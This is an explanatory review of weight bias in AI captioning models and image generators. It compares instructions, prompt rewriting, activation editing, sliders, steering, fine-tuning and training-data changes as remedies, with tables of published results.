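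The obvious explanation is a contrast effect. Alvero and colleagues cite experiments from the 1980s in which people rated others as less attractive after seeing very attractive people. The new study extends this effect from ratings of looks to decisions about jobs, but it tested only one job in one session, using faces chosen to be unusually attractive. Typical output from an image generator would probably affect each viewer less.

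The researchers did not vary the candidates' body size or report results for fat candidates. If comparison with generated faces hurts ordinary-looking applicants, it might hurt fat applicants more because generators rarely draw fat people, but this is an untested guess.

A contrast effect also differs from learning a stereotype. After seeing beautiful faces, someone could judge a fat applicant's looks more harshly without coming to believe that fat people are lazy. Neither Alvero and colleagues nor Warren and colleagues tested whether AI images of fat people change viewers' beliefs about laziness. The 2011 experiment came closer to testing this, but it used photographs and measured general attitudes.

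Warren and colleagues have published their pictures, which provide much of the material for a direct test. Researchers could show one group DALL-E 3's pictures of fat people on couches, a second group thin people on the same couches, and a third group fat people at work, then ask all three how hard-working they think fat people are. Asking again a few weeks later would show whether any change had lasted. The third group's answers would be the most useful to developers, because they would show whether drawing more fat people in ordinary jobs weakens the stereotype or only avoids adding to it.

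## Reducing the bias with instructions and rewritten prompts

Developers can try to reduce weight bias by changing the text a model receives instead of retraining the model. They can add an instruction to the question a user asks a captioning model, or have a language model rewrite a request before it reaches an image generator. Both methods work on models that outsiders cannot modify, but few researchers have tested them on bias about body size.

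### Five instructions for captioning models

Howard and colleagues added five instructions, one at a time, to their request for five keywords about a person's characteristics. Three of the instructions included the list "race, gender, age, body type, or other physical characteristics".

The table shows how each instruction changed the 90th percentile of MaxToxicity, the gap between the most and least toxic answers about a set of pictures that varied in body type and gender. A negative number means a smaller gap.

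| Instruction | BakLLaVA | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-13b | LLaVA-7b | LLaVA-Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting score) | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 1. "People should not be judged on the basis of their" [list], placed before the question | −0.07 | +0.05 | −0.07 | −0.09 | +0.03 |
| 2. "Please, avoid stereotyping and offensive language." | +0.03 | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.03 | +0.09 |
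| 3. "Do not use offensive or stereotypical language." | +0.02 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.04 | +0.08 |
| 4. "Do not base your judgement on the person's" [list] | −0.01 | −0.16 | −0.21 | −0.19 | +0.08 |
| 5. "Please, be mindful that people should not be judged based on their" [list] | 0.00 | +0.03 | −0.15 | −0.11 | +0.06 |

The fourth instruction roughly halved the score for three models, from 0.39 to 0.18 for LLaVA-13b, from 0.33 to 0.17 for InstructBLIP and from 0.42 to 0.23 for LLaVA-7b. It made almost no difference to BakLLaVA. All five instructions made LLaVA-Gemma worse, and the fourth raised its score from 0.30 to 0.38.

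Howard and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-Gemma, which has only about 2 billion parameters, may be too small to follow several instructions at once. Size can't explain why BakLLaVA didn't improve, because it is about as large as LLaVA-7b, which did. The three models that improved all use a version of the language model Vicuna, while BakLLaVA uses Mistral and LLaVA-Gemma uses Gemma. How developers trained the language model to follow instructions may therefore matter as much as its size, though five models are too few to tell.

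The wording also mattered. The fourth and fifth instructions have the same content, but the fourth is a command and the fifth is a reminder. The reminder worked less well in the three models that improved with the command. Politeness probably doesn't explain the difference, because the second and third instructions, one with "please" and one without, gave results within 0.02 of each other.

Howard and colleagues also tried the first instruction on other questions. It cut BakLLaVA's score for personality traits from 0.49 to 0.19 and its score for work ethic, the question closest to laziness, from 0.33 to about 0.10. But in the sets that combine body type with race, it raised BakLLaVA's work-ethic score by 0.07. In the body and gender sets, it also raised BakLLaVA's score for plain descriptions from 0.10 to 0.15. No other model improved noticeably on plain descriptions, so adding the instruction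 would not have helped a developer of an alt-text tool.

### What a lower toxicity score shows

A lower MaxToxicity score usually means the worst answers became milder. The answers may still associate fatness with laziness in more polite language.

Suppose a model calls a fat accountant "fat, lazy, sloppy", which scores 0.60 for toxicity, and a thin one "skilled, organised, precise", which scores 0.05, a difference of 0.55. With an added instruction, the model calls the fat accountant "large, relaxed, informal", which scores 0.10, and the difference shrinks to 0.05. But "relaxed" still suggests laziness, and the model calls only the thin accountant skilled.

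The word lists, competence counts and job ratings would help show this, but Howard and colleagues report only toxicity scores for the instructions. Those scores could also fall because a model declined to answer or left out the words "fat" and "obese", which may raise the scores by themselves.

Reducing insults is still worthwhile, even if the underlying association remains. A developer who uses such an instruction should test it with the exact model and question it will be used for, measuring toxicity and also counting words such as "lazy" and "skilled".

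### How prompt rewriting works

Suppose a user asks an image generator for "a photo of an accountant". A language model receives the request first, along with instructions from the developer. It identifies details the request leaves open, such as age, sex, ethnicity and body size, and predicts which of them the generator would fill in with a stereotype. It then writes one or more new prompts that specify some of the missing details, such as "a photo of a fat woman in her fifties working as an accountant". The generator makes images from the new prompts, which the user may never see.

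Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, tested this method by having four language models (ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral) rewrite 41 requests for three open image generators, Flux, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and a version of the older Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). Each generator produced four pictures from each original request and four from each language model's rewrite, for a total of 2,460 pictures.

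Rewriting the prompts made the pictures more varied. For job prompts in Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of people who were not white rose from 25 percent to between 48 and 57 percent, depending on which language model rewrote the prompts. With the original wording, eight requests produced no women and four produced no men. After Claude's rewriting, every request produced both women and men. One request produced only one sex after ChatGPT's rewriting, compared with two after Mistral's and seven after Llama's.

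Peinl found that ChatGPT and Claude were often better at rewriting prompts because they specified visible details. Weaker rewriters tended to add the word "diverse", which doesn't describe anything a generator can draw in a picture of one person. Some changed a request for one person to one for a diverse group.

### "Curvy" and "plus-sized"

Peinl counted sex, ethnicity, age and disability but not body size. The main evidence on weight comes from one request, "a model on the catwalk". The language models added larger women in response, without being asked specifically to vary weight.

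ChatGPT, Claude and Llama all wrote prompts for a "curvy" model. For these, Flux drew women who looked fit and had an ordinary build. They were less skinny than the other models, but not enough for a viewer to notice any attempt at variety. ChatGPT also asked for a "plus-sized" model, and Flux drew a visibly larger woman. SDXL made the "curvy" model look quite large and exaggerated the "plus-sized" one even more.

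The same word can therefore have too little effect in one generator and too much in another. The results come from too few pictures to show how often this happens. A developer could find out by generating a few hundred pictures with each candidate word and having people rate the bodies, as Warren and colleagues did for DALL-E 3. The candidates should include "fat", because a rewriter that avoids the word may use a euphemism that does not change the picture.

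Adding a word for body size to a prompt can also change other parts of the picture. Sobey found fewer positive facial expressions in pictures from prompts for larger bodies. If a rewriter changes "an accountant" to "a fat accountant", the accountant may therefore also look unhappy unless the prompt specifies the expression.

### "Person with obesity" or "obese person"

No published study appears to have tested whether person-first wording ("person with obesity" instead of "obese person") changes what a captioning model writes or an image generator draws.

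Person-first wording could reduce the bias or make it worse. It is common in medical writing, so a model may have learned to associate it with careful, respectful language, but also with clinics, scales and blood-pressure cuffs. An image generator might then draw an "accountant with obesity" as a patient but a "fat accountant" at a desk.

Researchers could run a simple test of wording by generating a hundred pictures each for "an obese accountant", "an accountant with obesity", "a fat accountant" and "a plus-sized accountant", then comparing body size, facial expression, clothing and setting. For captioning models, they could repeat the text-only test by Howard and colleagues with "a male accountant with obesity" in place of "an obese male accountant", and see whether the answers contain fewer words such as "lazy".

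### Whether the rewriter recognises the stereotype

A rewriter can counteract only the stereotypes it predicts. In Peinl's study, the language models did not predict that the generators would draw an "emotional person" as a woman, so they varied age, ethnicity and the emotion but did little to vary gender. A rewriter could just as easily fail to predict that "diligent" tends to produce thin people.

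Dai and colleagues measured how much it matters whether a prompt rewriter is given the specific stereotype. They had a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, rewrite the neutral prompts in their 2026 benchmark, and Qwen-Image generated images from the results. In one version, Qwen3-VL received only the prompt and an instruction to reduce stereotyping. In another, it also received the stereotype, such as the association between movers and men.

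Each picture received a bias score b from 0 to 5 and a value Y, which was 1 if the picture still matched the original prompt and 0 if it did not. The researchers combined the two:

S = 100 × average of [Y × (1 − b ÷ 5)]

A picture that matches the prompt and has a bias score of 3 gets 100 × (1 − 3 ÷ 5) = 40 points. The score is 0 for any picture that doesn't match the prompt, regardless of its bias score.

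| Prompt | Average bias | Pictures that match the request | Combined score S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.39 | 87.5% | 27.4 |
| Rewritten without a hint | 3.01 | 76.4% | 26.6 |
| Rewritten with the most similar stereotype from a database | 2.85 | 77.1% | 30.3 |
| Rewritten with the exact stereotype | 2.60 | 80.4% | 36.0 |

When the rewriter was not told the stereotype, rewriting prompts reduced bias but made more pictures stray from the request, so the combined score did not improve. For example, it added professional work clothes to "A mover helping with relocation", which did not address gender. When it was told the stereotype, it added "regardless of gender".

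Automatic search of the database found the right stereotype only 40 percent of the time. When Dai and colleagues removed that stereotype from the database, the benefit disappeared. When a second model scored a subset of the pictures, using the exact stereotype also reduced bias but did not significantly improve the combined score.

To reduce body-size bias, developers could use the DALL-E 3 study, which lists 40 words and the bodies generated for each. They could tell the prompt rewriter that "lazy" and "greedy" may produce fat people and that "diligent" and "charitable" may exclude them. Nobody appears to have tested whether this helps.

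### Instructions built into the generator

Many newer image generators use a language model to interpret the prompt. The language model follows a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions for interpreting and expanding requests. Park, An and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligned but Stereotypical?* that these instructions can add bias, even when they call only for more detail.

The researchers measured how unevenly the people in the pictures were distributed by gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. A score of 0 means equal shares and 1 is the maximum bias. The table shows their results for short job prompts such as "A botanist" in Qwen-Image and another open generator, SANA 1.5.

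| Method | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's system prompt | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| The same fairness instruction for every request | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| Rewritten user prompt | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| New system prompt for each request (FairPro) | 0.804 | 0.746 |

A general instruction to be fair made the bias slightly worse. Rewriting the user's prompt had little effect, partly because the rewrites could be vague. In one example, "A doctor" became "A healthcare professional in diverse settings", which varies the place instead of the person.

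FairPro, the researchers' own method, worked best. The language model first identifies stereotypes that a request might evoke, then writes a new system prompt for that request. It keeps whatever the user specified and varies the rest. Even with FairPro, the scores stayed high and most of the measured bias remained. The results for appearance also do not show what happened to body size, because appearance in this study includes features such as blonde hair.

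The makers of the leading commercial generators do not appear to have said whether their prompt rewriters add variety in body size. Peinl left out generators available only through a company's API because many already rewrite prompts, which would have made a second rewriter's effect hard to measure.

### Delays and unwanted changes

On Peinl's university system, the language model needed about 20 seconds to analyse a request and write new prompts, longer than the 14 seconds the image generator needed to draw four pictures. A smaller language model took less than a second but failed to anticipate the biases. FairPro was much faster, adding 5 percent to the running time of Qwen-Image and 23 percent to that of SANA 1.5.

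Rewriting a prompt can also change things the user wanted. Peinl's language models handled most historical requests sensibly, but Mistral turned three of four kings of England into women. Detailed requests caused more trouble. For example, the language models flagged a soldier's gun as a problem, even though the user had asked for it.

The equivalent mistake for body size would be to make someone fat when the user asked for a slim person, or the reverse. The rewriter should therefore leave body size alone whenever the user has specified it. It should also keep a real person's body size the same unless the user asks to change it.

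Smith and colleagues call adding words to prompts "a superficial patch rather than a cure", because the biased associations remain in the model and can reappear wherever nobody rewrites the prompt. That is a good reason to work on the model as well, but a user who receives a picture of a competent fat accountant benefits whether the change came from the prompt or the model.

### How many of four office workers should be fat?

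A rewriter that varies body size needs a target. Suppose a user asks for four office workers and says nothing else about them.

| Target | Fat | Not fat |
|---|---|---|
| Share of American adults (73 percent) | 4 × 0.73 = 2.9, or about three | About one |
| Share of the world's adults (43 percent) | 4 × 0.43 = 1.7, or about two | About two |
| Equal shares of the four BMI categories | Two (one overweight, one obese) | Two (one underweight, one normal) |
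| The user's context | Depends on the office | Depends on the office |

Matching population shares has the advantage of tying the pictures to real data. Peinl defines bias as an unfair departure from these shares, and argues that a rewriter need not make half of all firefighters women when women are 11 percent of Germany's volunteer firefighters and under 3 percent of its professionals. But someone has to choose the population, and reliable figures are often missing for narrower groups such as office workers. If employers discriminate against fat applicants, matching the real workforce would also reproduce the effects of that discrimination in the pictures.

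Equal shares require no statistics and guarantee that every group appears. *EquiSteer* (2026), a method that works inside the generator, aims for parity between slim, average and heavy bodies. But the result depends on how the developer divides people up. About a third of the workers would be heavy with three groups, but half would be overweight or obese with the four BMI categories. Park and colleagues, who measured bias against equal shares, acknowledge that the right distribution depends on context and remains an open question.

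A rewriter can use the user's context to handle requests that a general rule cannot. A company illustrating its staff handbook may want pictures that resemble its staff, and a leaflet about chairs for larger people should show larger people. Peinl suggests that rewriters could use national statistics and users' preferences. However, a rewriter often has little information about the user, and collecting more raises privacy concerns. It may also substitute a stereotype for the missing information, for instance by specifying only thin people for a gym scene.

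Population shares seem the best default for a general-purpose generator, but any context the user provides should take priority. The developer should apply these shares across many requests rather than to every set of four images. If each worker had a 43 percent chance of being fat, about one set in nine would contain no fat people (0.57⁴ ≈ 11 percent), even with the generator working as intended. To set the kind of limit Smith and colleagues call for, a developer could promise, for example, that 38 to 48 percent of people will be fat across several thousand requests where the user gives no context.

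### Adding fat people without weakening the link to laziness

A generator could meet such a target on average and still draw more fat people for "lazy" than for "diligent". DALL-E 3 drew 18 percent of lazy people and no diligent people as fat. Suppose a developer added a rewriter that asked for a fat person in a quarter of all requests and left the rest unchanged. If the generator always complied, the shares would be:

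Lazy: 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.18 = 38.5 percent

Diligent: 0.25 + 0.75 × 0 = 25 percent

The gap would shrink only from 18 to 13.5 percentage points. In practice, generators do not always follow the prompt, and they follow it less often when it contradicts a stereotype. When Dai and colleagues asked Qwen-Image for "a woman mover", it drew a man in every picture they sampled. Where its default was strongest, Qwen-Image followed 97 percent of requests that agreed with the stereotype but only 54 percent of those that contradicted it.

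If the benchmark's overall rates of 72 and 48 percent applied to weight, and every failed request produced someone who was not fat, the shares would be:

Lazy: 0.25 × 0.72 + 0.75 × 0.18 = 31.5 percent

Diligent: 0.25 × 0.48 + 0.75 × 0 = 12 percent

The gap would then be 19.5 points, slightly wider than before the developer added the rewriter. Users would see some fat, diligent people for the first time, which would be an improvement, but fatness would still be a sign of laziness in the images.

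A better rewriter would add a body size to every request that doesn't mention one. It would ask for both thin and fat people, in the same proportions for "lazy" as for "diligent". Any remaining difference in body size between the images for the two words would come from the generator's failure to follow the prompts, so the developer could measure that failure by comparing the images.

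## Reducing the bias by changing training data or the model

Instructions and rewritten prompts don't change a model's associations. Developers can weaken those associations by training the model on different data or by altering the part of its internal calculations that represents body size. Researchers have tested only some of these methods on body size.

| Remedy | Evidence on body size |
|---|---|
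| Training on counterfactual images | Tested, but only together with age and tattoos |
| Removing a direction from a vision-language model | Tested on how often the model mentions body type |
| Sliders for image generators | Able to handle it; the main comparison covers age, hair, sky and rust |
| Steering an image generator automatically | Tested on pictures of eight jobs |
| Fine-tuning a generator towards a target mix | Able to handle it; results cover gender, race and age |
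| Removing labels, filtering captions, adding image banks | Unclear |

### Training on counterfactual images

Howard, Madasu and colleagues also used the generated pictures used in the 2024 captioning study to further train three models that match images with text (CLIP, ALIP and FLAVA). A model trained on equal numbers of pictures of obese, skinny, young, old and tattooed doctors should become less likely to associate doctors with any one of these groups. The researchers held back the pictures of a fifth of the occupations to test the models on jobs that were not in the extra training.

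The test was an image search. The researchers gave each model a query that named only a job, such as "a construction worker", and examined the top results. The sets that vary body and gender contain ten types of person, so they took the top ten results, in which each type would ideally appear once. The skew for a type compares its actual share with that even share:

Skew = ln(share of the results ÷ even share)

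MaxSkew is the highest skew of any type. If three of the ten results show young women and no other type appears more often, MaxSkew is ln(0.3 ÷ 0.1) = 1.10. A perfectly even set of results scores 0.

| Model | Physical traits and gender, before | After | Physical traits and race, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.87 | 0.71 | 1.19 | 0.87 |
| ALIP | 1.28 | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.13 |
| FLAVA | 0.92 | 0.81 | 1.12 | 0.97 |

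The extra training helped all three models, even with unfamiliar jobs, but most of the skew remained. For physical traits and gender, the most overrepresented type of person in CLIP's results went from about 2.4 times its even share to about 2.0 times. But on a second measure, which checks the mix of people at many points down the list of results, FLAVA's score for physical traits and gender got slightly worse, from 0.38 to 0.40.

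Neither measure isolates body size. Suppose a model's top ten results show three young men, three skinny men, two young women and two skinny women. After training, they show two of each, plus a tattooed man and a tattooed woman. MaxSkew falls from 1.10 to 0.69, even though neither list includes an obese person.

The test also concerns jobs rather than character. Howard, Madasu and colleagues tried making similar pictures for 63 personality traits, such as "helpful", but dropped them because Stable Diffusion drew the traits poorly. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether CLIP became less likely to match a fat person with "lazy".

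The researchers measured the loss of accuracy only for the version of CLIP that they trained on race and gender. Its accuracy at recognising objects fell from 59.3 to 55.4 percent on ImageNet and from 83.4 to 79.7 percent on another collection, Caltech256. It got slightly better at finding the right caption for a photograph and slightly worse at finding the right photograph for a caption. The researchers call these losses minor, though a drop of about four percentage points might matter to a developer who uses CLIP mainly to recognise objects. They suggest that mixing in real photographs might reduce the losses.

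Generated training pictures can also introduce new stereotypes. The researchers noticed that most of the umpires, security guards and opera singers in their pictures looked overweight or obese. If the obese people also look gloomier or less tidy than the thin ones, a model trained on the pictures could learn that association too.

Retraining the CLIP image encoder to be perfectly balanced would remove only part of a captioning model's bias, because the language model can be biased too. The language models in the 2024 study produced insults about obese people from text alone.

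### Removing a direction from a vision-language model

While a model processes a picture and a question, each of its layers represents them as lists of numbers called activations. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers can remove the concept by subtracting whatever part of the activations lies along that direction. For activations x and a direction v of length 1:

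x′ = x − (x·v)v

The dot product x·v measures how far x extends along v. To calculate it, multiply the matching numbers and add the results.

This invented example uses two numbers, though real activations contain thousands. The vector v = (0.6, 0.8) points from thin to fat, and the activations for a picture of a fat accountant are x = (2, 1).

x·v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2

x′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

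An otherwise identical picture of a thin accountant produces the activations (1.4, 0.2). Their dot product with (0.6, 0.8) is 1, and subtracting (0.6, 0.8) also gives (0.8, −0.6). The model now represents the two accountants identically, so it cannot describe one as lazier than the other.

Ratzlaff, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Debias your Large Multi-Modal Model at Test-Time*, applied this formula to LLaVA-1.5 and Llama-3.2-Vision. To find the direction, they asked each model about the body type of the person in each of 256 generated pictures, averaged the activations at a middle layer, and subtracted the average for 256 ordinary pictures and questions. They then removed this direction from every layer of the language model while it generated later answers.

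The method, called PAR, was tested on 10,000 of the SocialCounterfactuals pictures with open-ended prompts like those in the captioning study, and compared with two ways of asking the model to revise its own answer. The table shows how often body type came up per 1,000 answers, as counted by a word search and by GPT-4o.

| Method | LLaVA, word search | LLaVA, GPT-4o | Llama, word search | Llama, GPT-4o |
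|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 111 | 329 | 101 | 259 |
| Model rewrites its answer without bias | 164 | 182 | 47 | 85 |
| Model explains its biases, then rewrites | 318 | 173 | 48 | 100 |
| Direction removed (PAR) | 31 | 158 | 24 | 121 |
| Direction estimated from each picture (PARzero) | 109 | 301 | 65 | 198 |

PAR cut mentions of body type by about half according to GPT-4o, and by about three-quarters according to the word search. For Llama, however, GPT-4o detected fewer mentions when the model rewrote its answer than with PAR. PARzero, which needs no sample pictures, made little difference to LLaVA.

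PAR also removed some useful information. On these pictures, LLaVA named the person's occupation 13 percent less often, and Llama named it 3 percent less often. Ratzlaff and colleagues found that LLaVA's descriptions were no less accurate, but they checked this only on pictures chosen to study race.

Fewer mentions of body type do not necessarily mean a weaker stereotype. "An idle man in a grey suit" doesn't mention size, so it would count as a success even if the model wrote it only about fat men. The researchers also measured how much the negativity of the answers differed between groups, but reported this only for race.

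Another reason for doubt is that Ratzlaff and colleagues found their direction by separating answers about body type from answers about other things, whereas v in the accountant example separates fat people from thin people. Removing their direction could stop a model from writing "obese" while it still detects that the person is fat and describes him as lazy. Counting words such as "lazy" and "skilled" in the altered models' answers, as the 2024 study did for unaltered models, would show whether this happens.

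Suppressing every mention of body size would deprive blind users of useful information. A slightly earlier paper by the group, *Debiasing Large Vision-Language Models by Ablating Protected Attribute Representations* (2024), points out that developers can adjust the method to the intended use while the model is running. An alt-text tool could therefore switch the method off when a user asks what someone looks like.

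### Sliders for body size

A slider gives the user of an image generator a control for one feature of the picture. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, built such controls for Stable Diffusion by training a small add-on to the model's weights, the numbers that it learned in training:

W = W₀ + αΔW

W₀ is the original weights, which stay fixed, and ΔW is the add-on. The user sets the slider position, α. At 0 the generator works as before, a higher value strengthens the feature, and a negative value produces its opposite. The add-on is small because it is the product of two narrow matrices. For a layer with 1,000 × 1,000 weights, an add-on of rank 4 needs 2 × 4 × 1,000 = 8,000 numbers instead of a million.

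A developer could train a body-size slider from two opposite prompts, "fat person" and "thin person". Training would teach the add-on to shift the generator's prediction of the noise in a picture:

New prediction = original prediction + η × (prediction for "fat person" − prediction for "thin person")

The constant η sets the strength of the shift during training. The difference between the two predictions may include features other than size, such as age or a sad expression. To limit this, Gandikota and colleagues repeat the comparison with other features held constant. When training an age slider, for example, they name the same race in both prompts. A body-size slider should also hold facial expression constant, since Sobey found fewer positive expressions in pictures of larger people.

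Developers can also train sliders on pairs of pictures. Gandikota and colleagues made one for eye size this way, and a developer could do the same for body size with pictures of one person at two weights.

A body-size slider would let a user choose a body size, but it wouldn't weaken the model's link between traits and body size. In the DALL-E 3 study, people drawn for "lazy" averaged 4.58 on the ten-point body scale and people drawn for "diligent" averaged 3.17. If a slider added two points to everyone, the gap would still be 1.41. A slider also leaves the original weights unchanged, so the stereotype remains the same when the slider is at 0, although Smith and colleagues group sliders with methods that make a model "unlearn" stereotypes.

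Sliders may be more useful for research. In the published comparison, an age slider changed people's apparent age more than Prompt-to-Prompt did and altered the rest of the picture less. Prompt-to-Prompt is the cross-attention control method used to make SocialCounterfactuals. A good body-size slider could therefore produce counterfactual pictures with fewer unintended differences than those in the 2024 captioning study.

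### Steering a generator automatically

*EquiSteer* selects a body type automatically, so the user doesn't have to. It works in the cross-attention layers, where the words of the prompt influence different parts of the picture. The researchers first used pairs of contrasting prompts to find one direction each for slim, average and heavy builds.

For each prompt, the system checks whether the activations already point strongly in one of these directions. If they do, it treats the prompt as specifying a body type and changes nothing. Otherwise it removes all three directions, much as in the formula above, and adds the direction for a randomly chosen body type.

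The researchers generated 1,000 pictures for each of eight jobs with Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and SANA-1.5, then used CLIP to sort the people by body type. The table shows the share of people CLIP classed as heavy.

| Job | SDXL, before | SDXL, after | SANA, before | SANA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 1% | 22% | 0% | 24% |
| Doctor | 0% | 14% | 0% | 3% |
| Pilot | 6% | 36% | 0% | 26% |
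| Technician | 0% | 3% | 0% | 15% |
| Teacher | 2% | 13% | 0% | 8% |
| Librarian | 3% | 5% | 0% | 9% |
| Nurse | 1% | 31% | 0% | 26% |
| Fashion designer | 1% | 34% | 0% | 32% |
| Average | 2% | 20% | 0% | 18% |

This is the clearest evidence that changing a generator's internal calculations can make heavy people appear when the prompt doesn't ask for them. Their average share was still well below the target of one third. In SDXL's images of librarians, the overall balance got worse because slim people became rarer and people of average build became more common.

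Steering also made the share of heavy people depend more on the job. In SDXL, the share was close to zero for every job before steering. Afterwards, heavy people made up 36 percent of pilots but only 3 percent of technicians. A method can therefore reduce underrepresentation while creating new differences between prompts. If steering also created such a difference between prompts with "lazy" and "diligent", the stereotype could persist.

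CLIP's mistakes may account for some of these differences. It classed every technician in SDXL's original pictures as average, perhaps because work clothes hide the body. When the researchers had GPT-4o label the pictures instead, they found a larger improvement in SDXL. The average distance of the three shares from one third fell from 0.257 to 0.098, compared with 0.317 to 0.220 using CLIP's labels. GPT-4o's labels had agreed well with those of two human annotators on a sample of 600 pictures.

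Steering gender, race, age and body type together did not weaken the effect on body type. The distance in SDXL, measured with CLIP's labels, fell to 0.162, lower than when the researchers steered body type alone. This may be because a wider mix of ages and genders also produced a wider mix of bodies.

The researchers did not test words that describe character, and the method could fail for those with the strongest stereotypes. It first checks for activations that point towards a body type. If a generator closely associates "gluttonous" with fat bodies, the check might treat the word as a request for a fat body and leave the image unchanged. *EquiSteer* acknowledges that the check sometimes blocks steering for prompts that specify nothing.

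### Fine-tuning towards a target mix

Fine-tuning changes a generator's behaviour through further training, which can aim for a particular mix of people. The generator produces a batch of pictures, a classifier estimates the mix of people in them, and training moves that mix closer to the target. Smith and colleagues describe a 2023 method that does this with the same kind of small add-on that sliders use.

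*EquiSteer* compares steering with fine-tuning in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only for gender. Fine-tuning raised the share of women among CEOs from 3 to 19 percent and the share of men among nurses from 1 to 21 percent. Steering came closer to equal shares, with 48 percent women among CEOs and 43 percent men among nurses.

Body-size bias may be harder to reduce by fine-tuning than gender bias. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that fine-tuning worked well for gender and race but less well for age. Like age, body size varies continuously, so a classifier has to draw lines between similar-looking people. CLIP's poor performance on body types suggests that developers should check the classifier against human ratings before training on its judgements.

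Unlike a slider, fine-tuning could target the stereotype directly. A developer could train the generator to draw fat people as often for "lazy" as for "diligent", at whatever population share seemed appropriate. Training only on job prompts might leave the link between fatness and laziness in place.

Fine-tuning a model later can weaken such corrections. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) examined generators that researchers had edited to reduce gender bias in six occupations. Four common fine-tuning methods all weakened the correction in every occupation. People often fine-tune open generators for a new style or subject, so a developer who corrected a weight stereotype could not assume that fine-tuned versions would keep the correction.

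Developers also need to check whether a remedy causes other problems. Smith and colleagues found no standard benchmark for remedies in image generators. They recommend measuring the reduction in bias along with image quality, how well pictures follow the prompt, performance on unfamiliar concepts and harmful side effects. Developers should also measure other biases, because the version of CLIP that Hamidieh and colleagues found least biased about gender was the most biased about race.

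### Removing labels and filtering captions

Developers can also try to prevent the association by changing the original training data. The full ImageNet collection sorted pictures of people into categories that included insults. In *Towards fairer datasets* (2020), Kaiyu Yang and colleagues proposed filtering and rebalancing these categories.

Removing an insulting label can help a model that learns to predict labels, because a model trained on pictures of fat people labeled "slob" will learn to label them that way too. But iGPT, the model with the strongest measured preference for thin people over fat people, learned from ImageNet's photographs without their labels. Deleting a label would have changed its training only if the pictures were removed too. CLIP and most image generators learn from web captions, so they need a different remedy.

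Filtering out captions that insult fat people would miss much of the problem, because a caption such as "Sedentary lifestyles drive obesity" contains no insult but still links obesity with inactivity. Deleting every image whose caption contains "fat" or "obese" would remove many of the pictures from which a generator learns to draw fat people, so it could draw them even less often and with more mistakes.

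Rewriting captions seems more promising than removing pictures. A developer could keep a picture in the training data and caption it "A man eating a burger on a couch", which doesn't present the man as an example of obesity. The data would still show too many fat people on couches, so the developer would also need to add more pictures of fat people doing other things.

Smith and colleagues also raise two general objections to reducing bias by changing the training data. Retraining a large generator from scratch is often too expensive, and removing data can leave a model less able to handle unfamiliar requests. Their survey reports no results on how data curation affects weight stereotypes.

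### Adding pictures from non-stigmatising image banks

Some health organisations offer journalists free photographs of fat people working, exercising, shopping or seeing a doctor, fully dressed and with their faces visible. These photographs lack the features that Rao and colleagues counted as stigmatising, so they could serve as better training data.

A bank of 1,000 photographs would have little effect if a developer just added it to a web-scale dataset, because it would make up 0.00025 percent of a dataset with 400 million images. It would matter much more in fine-tuning, where the training set is small. For comparison, the part of SocialCounterfactuals that varies body and gender contains about 50,000 pictures.

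The captions would need as much care as the photographs. If every photograph of a fat person were captioned "person with obesity", a model might learn to draw more dignified pictures for that phrase but still draw only thin people when asked for an accountant. Captioning a photograph of a fat accountant "an accountant checking a spreadsheet" would connect a fat person with the job. Some captions should also mention body size, so that the model can still follow a request for a fat accountant.

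Neither the experiments by Howard, Ratzlaff and their colleagues nor *EquiSteer* included image banks. Researchers could test a bank by fine-tuning one copy of a generator on its photographs and another on the same number of ordinary stock photographs with equally detailed captions, then giving both copies the 40 words from the DALL-E 3 study. If the bank helped, the copy trained on it would draw more fat people for "diligent" than the other and show a smaller difference between "diligent" and "lazy".
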